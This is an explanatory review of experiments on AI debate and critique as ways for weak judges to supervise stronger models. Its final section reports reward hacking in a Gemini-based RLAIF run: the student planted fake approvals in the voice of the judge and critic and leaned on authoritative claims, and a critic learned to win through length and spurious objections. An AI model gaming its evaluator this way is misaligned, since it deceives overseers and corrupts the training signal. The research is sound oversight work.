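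Lang and colleagues conclude that the ensemble works because the arguments are diverse, and that a single small model may be unable to make full use of a long debate. This is plausible, and it fits with the trouble that Sang and colleagues' smaller supervisor had with debates. Another possibility is that four debates reveal Qwen-14B's own opinion more accurately than one. In any one debate, the dishonest side may happen to argue well or the honest side poorly. If the honest side usually has the better case, averaging over four debates reduces the effect of this chance variation. Debate would still be useful, but the benefit would come from repeating it, and the supervisor would not need to be very good at judging any single debate.

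Every ensemble that Lang and colleagues compare reads debate transcripts, so part of the gain could in principle come from combining supervisors rather than from debate. But the finetune ensemble, whose four supervisors read the same transcripts, barely improves on a single supervisor. Four supervisors that read no transcripts and differ only in their random seeds would therefore probably not do much better than one either.

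But different seeds are a weak source of diversity, and other studies have found stronger ones. Sang and colleagues improved most of their students by using bagged supervisors, without help from a stronger model. Cui and colleagues combine weak models whose errors complement one another and report much better supervision. In *EnsemW2S*, the training of each new weak model concentrates on what the earlier ones got wrong, and the resulting labels improve the student by up to 3.2%. The models and tasks differ too much to rank these methods against the debate ensemble. A direct comparison would be useful because the debate ensemble needs up to 240,000 turns from a large model per task (three turns in each of four debates on up to 20,000 examples).

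Another useful control would be to give the four supervisors four different background notes instead of debates. Notes helped in the earlier SciQ experiment, where debate did not. If four notes worked as well as four debates, the benefit would come from repeated access to the stronger model's knowledge rather than from the disagreement between debaters.

Lang and colleagues also varied the size of the ensemble on SciQ and AnthropicHH. They report a clear improvement from three members to four and almost none from adding a fifth or sixth. This is odd, because each added member normally helps a little less than the one before. The differences are less than a point, so noise could explain the jump. If Lang and colleagues used the same test scores to choose four members, the headline results may also be slightly too high.

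Other attempts to pool AI judges have gone less well. Carro and colleagues found that panels of AI judges brought no overall improvement, and that in panels of identical models, incorrect positions seemed at least as persuasive as correct ones. The supervisors in the Qwen experiment did not see one another's verdicts, so one supervisor's mistake could not affect the others' verdicts. This may be a reason to average independent verdicts rather than let the judges confer.

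### Longer debates

Three turns are the fewest that let each debater criticize the other. Lang and colleagues tried up to six turns on SciQ and AnthropicHH, and the students' accuracy fell steadily after the third. They attribute this to the debaters, which had more trouble processing the transcript and following instructions as the debate grew longer. The supervisor may also have been unable to handle the extra text. The two explanations are hard to separate because the paper does not report the supervisors' accuracy or test them on long debates by stronger debaters.

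Longer debates can help in some cases. In a reinforcement learning experiment with a different setup, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a third turn improved results when the judge had been made too weak to solve the problems alone. With a stronger judge, preliminary runs showed no advantage over two turns. The best length probably depends on how much the judge needs the debate and how long the debaters can keep it coherent.

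### Consultancy and market-making

In Lang and colleagues' version of consultancy, one copy of Qwen-14B argued for a randomly chosen answer in a single turn. The resulting students scored within 0.2 points of plain training on every task, so consultancy did not help. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a fairly weak baseline, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. *When does debate help a weak judge?* also notes that debate has tended to look better in studies with this kind of consultant.

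*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes market-making as an alternative to debate. One model, the predictor, predicts what a person will think about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model, the adversary, looks for an argument that will move this prediction as far as possible. The predictor then makes a new prediction that takes the argument into account, and the two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing. After training, developers keep the predictor to answer questions and discard the adversary.

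The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. Suppose a share that pays $1 if a claim is true costs 60 cents, and a trader has an argument that will raise the price to 80 cents. The trader can buy at 60 cents, present the argument and gain 20 cents per share. A trader with an argument against the claim can profit by betting against it. If the price stays at 60 cents even though traders are free to do this, nobody has an argument left that would move it.

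The adversary must care only about its next move, or it could earn more by releasing its information in small pieces and profiting from each one. Hubinger saw this as an advantage, because he thought it would be easier to check that a model is not planning several steps ahead than to check how far ahead it is planning. He also argued that the final prediction would reflect every persuasive argument, whereas a debate reflects only the best arguments for two positions. But he conceded that false arguments might persuade people more than true ones. In that case, a person could settle on a wrong answer that no further argument would change.

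Lang and colleagues tested only a simple part of this proposal. An unassisted Qwen-7B chose an answer, and Qwen-14B, the adversary, wrote one argument for the other answer. The supervisor then trained on questions accompanied by these arguments. They ran no second round and did not train the adversary. The students did better than with plain training only on SciQ, by 0.1 points, and did 0.4 points worse on BoolQ.

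This is roughly what one would expect from the design. Since the unassisted Qwen-7B is right about 90% of the time on SciQ, the adversary had to defend the wrong answer on about nine questions in ten. The supervisor could therefore do well by rejecting whatever answer the argument defended. But its labels would then only match the unassisted Qwen-7B's answers, and a student trained on them should perform about as well as one whose supervisor had no help. The poor result may reflect this shortcut and probably has little bearing on the full proposal. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) has since revisited market-making as a way for several language models to reach an answer together.

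It is also unclear whether the comparison with debate was fair. Lang and colleagues say that they use four supervisors unless stated otherwise, but they do not say whether this applied to consultancy and market-making. If it did, and each supervisor read a different argument, the results would suggest that averaging over several AI-written texts is not enough to match debate and that the exchange between opponents matters. If these methods used one supervisor, the right comparison is with a single debate-trained supervisor, and debate's lead shrinks to 0.1 to 0.4 points over consultancy and 0 to 0.6 points over market-making. Even this comparison somewhat favors debate, because its transcripts had three turns and the alternatives had one.

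### A student that learns from its own arguments

The debaters and the student all began as Qwen-14B, so the labels may pass the student's own knowledge back to it, as in the experiment with background notes. Lang and colleagues intended this, since they aimed to extract the strong model's knowledge and use it to supervise that same model. But the experiment doesn't show whether the supervisors learned to distinguish good arguments from bad ones or their labels simply moved closer to the answers Qwen-14B already tended to give.

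Lang and colleagues do not report Qwen-14B's accuracy before training, which they would need to show how much the student already knew. Repeating the experiment with equally capable debaters from another model family, whose knowledge has different gaps, would help distinguish between the explanations. If the student improved just as much, its own knowledge could hardly be the main source of the gain.

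*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, shows that a strong model can also improve its own training labels without debate. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the student, Qwen-14B, knew the answer to a question. When the predicted probability was above 0.8, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise, it trained on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, this raised the student's accuracy from 88.1% to 90.6% on SciQ, from 80.9% to 83.4% on BoolQ and from 81.4% to 83.9% on CosmosQA.

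Much of this improvement came from an extra training task, however. Lang and colleagues used the correct answers in a separate dataset, ARC, to mark which questions Qwen-14B got right and which it got wrong. The classifier learned to tell the two apart, and the student trained on this task at the same time. A control student that did the extra training but kept all its weak labels reached 90.0% on SciQ, 82.6% on BoolQ and 82.3% on CosmosQA. Replacing weak labels with the student's own answers, without the adjustment for similar questions, added only 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 points. Training a student on its own answers seems to help, but by less than the headline improvement. The gains are about as large as those from the debate ensemble, although the supervisors were different and neither paper compares the two methods directly.

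### Replications and wider gaps

No independent replication of the debate pipeline seems to have appeared by October 2026, with either the same models or larger ones. Lang and colleagues recommended testing it on larger and more advanced models, such as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2, and noted that their two models differed only in size. Future strong models may be better at reasoning and planning, which could make them more useful debaters but also make their deceptive arguments more persuasive.

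Repeating the experiment with a weaker supervisor would make an effect easier to measure. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the unassisted Qwen-1.8B scored 83.8% on SciQ, 9.6 points below the ceiling, while Qwen-7B was 3.4 points below it. With the wider gap, a one-point error in the student's accuracy would change PGR by about 10 points instead of 29. A test with Qwen-1.8B would also show whether training helps a supervisor of that size use debates, particularly if it included an ensemble without debate and reported label accuracy.

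Later work by other researchers, including *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), uses a weak judge's verdicts as rewards. In that setting, the judge has to assess a stronger model's own answers.

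## When a critic improves a weak judge's labels

Lang and colleagues trained a student on labels from debate-trained supervisors but did not report how accurate those labels were. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal measured how much a debate improves a weaker model's verdicts but did not train a student. Their experiment therefore tests only the first two links of the chain, the quality of the AI help and the supervisor's use of it.

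### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. They then write two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is correct. The critic may agree with the proposer, and the prompts describe the exchange as a collaborative review that both sides can win, whereas in the debates of Sang and colleagues and of Lang and colleagues, one side always had to defend a falsehood.

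The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer solves the problem and argues for its own solution with no critic present. Because the proposer picks the answer, it never has to argue for one it believes is wrong, which makes this a stronger baseline than the consultancy of Michael and colleagues. Elasky and colleagues also tried two shorter formats, one where the judge gets no help beyond the solution itself and one where it also sees the critic's opening assessment but no further speeches.

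The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a solution is correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the model has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. The judge could read the whole problem and solution, so the debaters had no hidden information to reveal, but they were better at the tasks. Working alone, the debater models solved 61–74% of the problems and the judges solved 13–65%.

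### Macro-F1

Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge could look accurate by accepting everything. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all 100 is right 75 times. A judge that accepts 60 of the 75 correct solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones is also right 75 times, but only this second judge's labels help distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones.

Macro-F1 separates the two judges. For each class of solution, correct or wrong, F1 combines precision (how often the judge is right when it puts a solution in that class) with recall (how many of the solutions in that class it finds):

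F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

| | Accepts everything | Accepts 60 of 75, rejects 15 of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| F1, correct solutions | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| F1, wrong solutions | 0 | 0.55 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

The choice of measure matters because a judge that hears only the proposer tends to agree with it, and accuracy would not show how poorly such a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. In a June 2026 post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues calculate that a judge who always agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on the ARC puzzles would be 60.8% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

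A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected in a comment that when two judges guess at random, the one that splits its verdicts more evenly usually gets a higher macro-F1. Debate could therefore raise the score just by making the judge less agreeable. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect would account for about 1 point of a 14-point gain on one of their pairs (a point being 0.01 of macro-F1). Accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points over consultancy on the three pairs where debate helped. This seems to answer the objection for gains of that size.

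### Three pairs that gained and two that did not

The table gives macro-F1 for each pair of models. The last column is the gain from debate over consultancy, in points.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critique | Full debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | +14.0 |
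| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | −0.2 |

On the first three pairs, debate also beat showing the judge the solution alone, by 15 to 19 points. The gains on the last two pairs are too small to distinguish from zero. This comparison matters for a labeling pipeline because a supervisor could always work without the consultant. On both Qwen pairs, the judge still did worse with a second consultant than with debate, so the benefit does not come just from giving the judge more text.

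The first gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. Elasky and colleagues originally instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and construct its own test, which could backfire. In one debate, the judge overruled both debaters because of a supposed indexing bug that the code already guarded against. Removing these instructions raised the large Qwen pair's score from 0.692 to 0.774 with consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 with debate, which cut the gain to 7.3 points. About half of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that lowered the consultancy score. Elasky and colleagues did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains may be inflated too.

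The main benefit of debate over consultancy was that judges endorsed fewer wrong solutions. As a share of all problems, these false endorsements fell by 7.3 percentage points for the large Qwen pair, 10.0 for Gemini and 9.2 for Opus, while wrongful rejections stayed rare. As a share of wrong solutions, they fell from roughly 60% to a third for the large Qwen pair and from about 70% to nearly half for Opus. The Opus judge would therefore still reward a model for nearly half of its wrong solutions.

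Compared with no help, debate made Opus 4.5's labels much more accurate overall but no less likely to reward a wrong answer. On its own, Opus 4.5 was too strict and wrongly rejected a correct solution on 21.0% of the puzzles. After debate it did so on 0.8%, but its false endorsements rose slightly, from 16.0% to 18.5%.

### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairs with two conditions. One is that the critic must tell correct solutions from wrong ones better than the unaided judge does. The paper's error rates give the following accuracies, in percent.

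| Debaters and judge | Judge, solution only | Critic's own verdict | Judge, full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 78.3 | 89.4 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 75.8 | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 63.0 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 83.3 | 79.8 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 74.9 | 76.4 | 77.6 |

Critiques improved the judge's labels only when the critic was clearly better than the judge at checking solutions. In the three pairs that gained, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge. In the smaller Qwen pair it was barely more accurate, and in the gpt-oss pair it was less accurate. The debater model's being better at checking solutions than at producing them doesn't explain the gains, because this was true of every debater model, including the two whose judges gained nothing.

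The best evidence for this condition comes from changing the judge. Elasky and colleagues kept the large Qwen pair's programming transcripts but replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had written them. The consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the debate score barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge could find most of the errors without help. With the simpler prompt, the remaining advantage was no longer statistically significant.

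In the table, where debate helped, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic, so a developer could have skipped the judge and used the critic's verdict as the label. The reason to keep a judge is that the critic may not be trustworthy. But nobody trained or instructed these critics to mislead, so the experiment can't show how well a judge would protect against a critic that does.

A critic can help a judge even by raising an objection it later drops, as one of the puzzle transcripts shows. In each example, the output grid contained the smaller input grid within a larger pattern. The proposer's grid contained the input twice, at the top left and the bottom right. In the consultancy version of this puzzle, the judge accepted the consultant's explanation that the grid had four related quadrants, and checked only rows that fitted it. In the debate, the critic noticed the second copy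 and questioned whether it was a mistake, but it couldn't work out what belonged there instead, so it agreed with the proposer. The judge returned to the second copy, concluded that the input appears exactly once in every example, and rejected the grid, which was wrong in 165 cells.

The critic reached the wrong verdict in this debate, but the judge needed the objection it had raised and then abandoned to choose the right label. Comparing how often critics and judges are right does not capture this kind of help.

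### Checking the critique or taking it on trust

The other condition is how the judge uses a critique. The judge can test the critic's claim, for instance by running the suggested input through the program, or treat it as testimony to summarize and weigh against what the proposer said.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own work before reaching a correct verdict. With a critic present, judges in the three successful pairs did so in 91–100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. The critic seems to have led these two judges to do less of their own work. No one has checked Claude's ratings against human ratings, so the size of the drop is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

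A programming problem about trees shows how debate can help a judge check a solution. The program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*, or report that none exists. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only sums below *n*. When the judge saw only the solution, it traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. After the debate, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found that the program built a tree with a sum of 5, and rejected the program.

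Elasky and colleagues present this as a case in which the critic raised the correct bound and the judge verified it. In the full transcript in their appendix, however, the critic agreed with the proposer throughout. In its recorded reasoning, the critic derived the bound of 2*n* − 1 and suspected a bug, but it set the suspicion aside because its instructions forbade it to change position. The judge did check, and it overruled the mistaken critic by marking both debaters wrong.

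Elasky and colleagues' example of testimony also needs correcting. The problem asks how many grid points one must block so that no path leads out of a circle of radius *n*. The proposer's program doubled a number until it was at least *n*, then multiplied it by four. The critic disagreed, wrongly claiming that the program computed 4 × *n*. The judge noticed the misreading and accepted the program with 99% confidence, although the program was wrong. The code printed in the full transcript contains a special case for *n* = 0, which they say the judge invented.

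The judge did not check the formula, which both debaters had stated as the correct answer to the problem. It took the formula on trust and used it to fill in the "expected" column of its own test table. The formula gives 32 for every radius from 5 to 8, although larger circles need more blocked points. The critic counts as correct here because it argued against a program that was wrong, but it gave the judge no valid reason to reject that program.

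Critics also invented flaws in correct solutions, on 3.0–10.7% of the programming problems but no more than 1.7% of the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does can easily seem plausible to a judge that can't run it, whereas the judge can quickly detect a false rule for a puzzle by checking it against several worked examples.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* later reports figures that cast doubt on how much the judge's checking matters. On the large Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair, whose judges supposedly deferred more. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop and makes the pairs hard to compare. Even so, Elasky and colleagues conclude that their judges were probably "rubber stamping"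 the critic's view much of the time, despite instructions to verify it.

This is hard to reconcile with a judge that did its own work in nearly every correct verdict. A written test shows that the judge did some work, but the test may not have decided the verdict. Of the two conditions, the critic's advantage in accuracy has better support. It is uncertain whether successful judges verify critiques or adopt the critic's view and then write a convincing check. Human labelers can also over-trust a critique.

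### One critique instead of a debate

The speeches after the critic's opening assessment had no measurable benefit. On the three successful pairs, judges that read the full debate and judges that read only the solution and the opening critique gave the same verdict on 94–99% of problems. The speeches did change the smallest Qwen judge's verdicts, turning 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

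This result matters for anyone collecting many labels, because critiques cost less than debates. When a solution already existed, a critique and verdict from the large Qwen pair cost about 2 cents per programming problem, against 6 cents for a full debate. For the Gemini pair, the costs were 13 and 49 cents per puzzle. The finding applies to critics not trained to deceive. If a critic learned to invent persuasive flaws, the proposer's right to reply could matter more. Elasky and colleagues also limit their claim to labeling without training.

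### Five pairs and checkable answers

Five pairs are weak evidence for two separate conditions, especially since both conditions hold in three pairs and both fail in the other two. No pair had a better critic with a judge that ignored it, or a careful judge with a critic that had nothing to add. Elasky and colleagues describe the two null results as failures to use the critic's signal, but gpt-oss's critic was less accurate than the judge alone, so it may have provided little signal to use.

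General capability could also explain the pattern. The successful pairs include the most capable models in the experiment, and four of their six models are from the Gemini and Claude families, which were tested only on puzzles. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the critic's advantage from these differences. The puzzle results come from only 120 items, so the 95% confidence interval for the Opus gain is wide, from 6 to 26 points. The experiments on gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair were larger, but could still have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points.

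The June update added three pairs on mathematics problems, and debate beat consultancy on two of them. One of the two was gpt-oss, so the same models can benefit on one kind of task and not on another. But the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 with consultancy, 0.746 with debate and 0.750 with the solution alone, so debate came out ahead only because consultancy made the judge worse. Debate did help the large Qwen pair, raising its score from 0.641 with no help to 0.690, but a single critique raised it further, to 0.709.

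The critic and judge in every pair came from the same model family. They may miss the same errors, or a judge may more easily follow the reasoning of a model from its own family. Elasky and colleagues planned to test critics paired with judges from different families.

A program can check the answers to all of these tasks, but the answer key can still be wrong. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that on another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, the judge endorsed 90% of the solutions marked wrong after debate, but only 30% when it saw the solution alone. They traced the increase to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. In one problem, the instructions say that a series of dates includes both the first and the last day, so January 1 to January 10 should give ten entries, but the test requires nine. The benchmark therefore counts it as an error when a judge correctly accepts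 a solution with ten entries. An automated review found defects in 57% of the 1,140 problems. These experiments did not test whether critiques help with research proposals or essays, which have no answer key.

### Earlier results with hidden and visible text

Experiments before 2026 suggested that debate helps mainly when the debaters can see something the judge can't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text hidden from the judge. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate beat consultancy in this setting, but the advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too. Part of the benefit therefore came from debaters finding and quoting the relevant passages.

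Kenton and colleagues argued that superhuman systems will surpass people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to information, so experiments should include such gaps. They compared debate with consultancy and with a judge answering alone on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate's advantage was weak or absent. The 2026 results do not contradict this, because Kenton and colleagues always had one debater oppose the other, whereas a critic that is free to agree gives the judge an honest second opinion. The formats differ too much to show whether stronger models or the critic's freedom to agree explains the different results.

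Training can help even when the debaters are opponents. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about long texts, and judges then answered more accurately. Training consultants to persuade a judge did not improve accuracy. This is some evidence that, at least in reading comprehension, training debaters to win does not simply make them better at deceiving.

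Another approach is to train the judge, as Lang and colleagues did. The post *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reports how much this improves the judge's verdicts. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult exam questions with ten options each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong option, and two copies of GPT-4o then debated for three turns, one defending that option and the other the correct one. The judge, GPT-3.5, trained on 500 of these debates with the correct answers. A second, "blind" GPT-3.5 judge trained on the same questions and answers without the debates, so practice with the questions alone can't explain a difference between the two judges.

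On 1,000 new questions, the blind judge was right 69.2% of the time and the debate judge 73.2%. When the debaters wrote four versions of each turn and kept the best, the debate judge's accuracy rose to 75.2%. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, accuracy was 73.0% blind, 79.3% with debate, and 79.8% when the debaters kept the best of four versions. A GPT-3.5 judge that wasn't trained on debates did no better than the blind judge, whichever model debated.

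Arguments can evidently help a trained judge even when they come from a model no more capable than the judge. GPT-4o mini gained almost five points from debates between copies of itself, perhaps because two opposing cases lead the judge to consider facts it would not have thought of alone. GPT-3.5 gained only about half a point from debates between copies of itself, which fits the idea that helpers must know more than the judge.

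A commenter pointed out that the judge had trained on GPT-4o's debates and might do best with them because they were familiar rather than because GPT-4o argued better. The post gives some reason to take this seriously. The benefit disappeared when the training debates came from a mixture of weaker and stronger debaters, presumably because the judge learned to ignore the arguments.

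## Reinforcement learning on the verdicts of a weak judge who hears a debate

The judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment assessed solutions from models that had not been trained to win their approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind trained a stronger model on a weak judge's verdicts, with and without a critic. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the rewards come from another model instead of a human.

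The experiment tests the first three links of the chain. It uses the accuracy of the judge's verdicts during training as a combined measure of the critic's help and the judge's use of it. It also compares students trained with and without that help. It does not test generalization to harder questions, because the test problems came from the same pool as the training problems.

### A student that searches for the judge's mistakes

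Sang et al. and Lang et al. had their supervisors label a fixed set of examples before the student trained. Some labels were wrong, but the student could not cause more labeling errors and, at worst, could learn to copy the existing ones.

Reinforcement learning generates its labels during training. The student writes solutions, the judge scores them, training makes the high-scoring kind more likely, and the student then writes new ones. If the judge accepts a wrong solution because it sounds confident, the judge will see more confident solutions in later rounds. The judge's accuracy at the start is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy later. Researchers call it reward hacking when a student raises its reward in this way without getting better at the task.

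### One training step

The tasks were mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. The student was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own, and the student started slightly below this level but soon passed it.

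The student played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticized Alice's solution. Both roles used the same weights, so every update to one also changed the other. In the basic debate, a training step went as follows.

1. For each problem, chance decided whether to train Alice or Bob.
2. To train Alice, the model wrote several solutions to the problem and one critique of each. To train Bob, it wrote one solution and several critiques of it.
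3. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and decided whether Alice's final answer was correct. It did this eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favored Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25.
4. The model learned from the rewards for the role in training. The other role's text served only as context.

Alice and Bob each reasoned in private first, and the judge saw only what they wrote afterwards. Bob lost reward for exceeding a word limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The researchers compared four kinds of training.

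| Training | What the judge reads | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Alice's solution | Judge's verdicts |
| Debate | Solution and Bob's critique | Judge's verdicts |
| Debate with rebuttal | Solution, critique and Alice's reply | Judge's verdicts |
| Training on correct answers | No judge | Match with the correct answer |

The last kind provides the strong ceiling. In the other three, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure results.

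### Where reward and accuracy part

To detect reward hacking, the researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness. If TP and FP are the correct and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the wrong and correct solutions it rejects, then

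MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Suppose that 70 of Alice's 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Alice's average reward is 0.74 and the MCC is 0.66. Later, Alice is more persuasive but no better at mathematics. There are still 70 correct solutions, but the judge now accepts 69 of those and 27 of the wrong ones, so the average reward rises to 0.96 while the MCC falls to 0.20.

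Something similar happened in the baseline, as the next table shows. All results are for problems outside the training set.

| Training | Reward | Judge's MCC | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Keeps rising | Falls steadily | 72.6% | Declines |
| Debate | Rises less | Stable for much longer | 74.7% | Holds |
| Training on correct answers | – | – | 77.3% | Levels off |

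Debate raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points, which is 45% of the distance between the baseline and training on correct answers. The researchers call this percentage the performance gap recovered, but they measure it from the baseline student, which had already trained on the judge's verdicts, rather than from the weak supervisor. Measured from the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, the baseline student recovers 56% of the gap and the debate student 76%. This comparison is approximate because the students trained on the judge's verdicts, not the judge's solutions.

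The researchers consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without the correct answers would see the baseline's reward go up and could not tell when to stop training.

The difference between the peaks is also less certain. The researchers used the correct answers to find each run's peak, then reported accuracy from the same test data. They calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison uses three baseline runs and four debate runs, and the ceiling comes from a single run.

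Slower training may explain part of the stability. The researchers cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they do not show how fast the judge would have failed at the lower rate. But when the researchers matched Alice and Bob against each other from different points in a debate run, both seemed to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through. This suggests the debate run was not simply a slower version of the baseline, though a baseline run at the lower rate would be a better test.

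### Solutions that include their own approval

In the baseline, where Bob did not take part, Alice learned to add comments to its solutions in the voice of the judge or Bob. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Alice also relied on authoritative language and unjustified shortcuts, and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

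In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in that order during the day, and the secretary always types the top letter. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 is finished. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters after lunch. Alice reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point after lunch. For each set of *k* earlier letters that could remain, there are therefore *k* + 2 possible orders instead of one, for a total of 704.

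Alice's solution included a passage in which "Bob" checked each step and found no flaws, then one in which the judge found the logic sound. The real judge repeated Alice's argument and accepted 128. A critic that asked when letter 9 arrives would have exposed the mistake.

These tricks can work on almost any problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. The researchers think this may be why rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards for correct answers did. When they trained on a fifth of the data, the student that learned from correct answers lost much more of its reward on new problems than the baseline student did. So even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect the student's behavior on many others.

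### What the critic learned

Late in debate training, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it no longer showed the baseline's other habits. Bob had learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. Bob had also learned to quibble about the problem's wording, such as whether numbers had to be real. This sometimes won Bob a vote but seldom a majority.

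In one debate, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. It calculated a lower limit for part of the expression and assumed that some three numbers would reach it. Bob replied that no such numbers exist. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed with Bob and rejected the answer. Alice's answer was about 15.86 and the true minimum is about 15.97, so the judge would not have noticed the mistake from the size of the answer.

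Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Its reward depended only on Alice losing, and this outweighed the instructions. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment had no such incentive. When Bob objects to nearly everything, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects and has to assess the content of the objection.

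Without the word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. The researchers now think that a critic will learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict it. But a limit of 150 words also stops Bob from fully explaining a subtle error. The researchers report that Wells and colleagues also saw the student's accuracy rise in a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, but with a critic that exploited the judge through spurious objections.

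To find out why Bob stopped improving, the researchers trained it separately, with a reward based partly on the correct answers. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. Bob can evidently learn to recognize wrong solutions but has trouble convincing the judge, whose verdicts may be too noisy or too hard to change for Bob to learn from them.

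Part of the difficulty may be that the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed solution can still end in the right answer. After Bob exposes a flaw, the judge may still have to solve the problem to reach a verdict, which is much harder than checking one step.

### Alternatives that failed

In preliminary runs, the student was no more accurate than the baseline, and sometimes less accurate, when the critic did not train alongside Alice. Elasky and colleagues found that an untrained critic can improve verdicts on a fixed set of solutions. It perhaps failed here because Alice can learn to get past an unchanging critic, just as it learns to get past an unchanging judge. Allowing draws did not help either.

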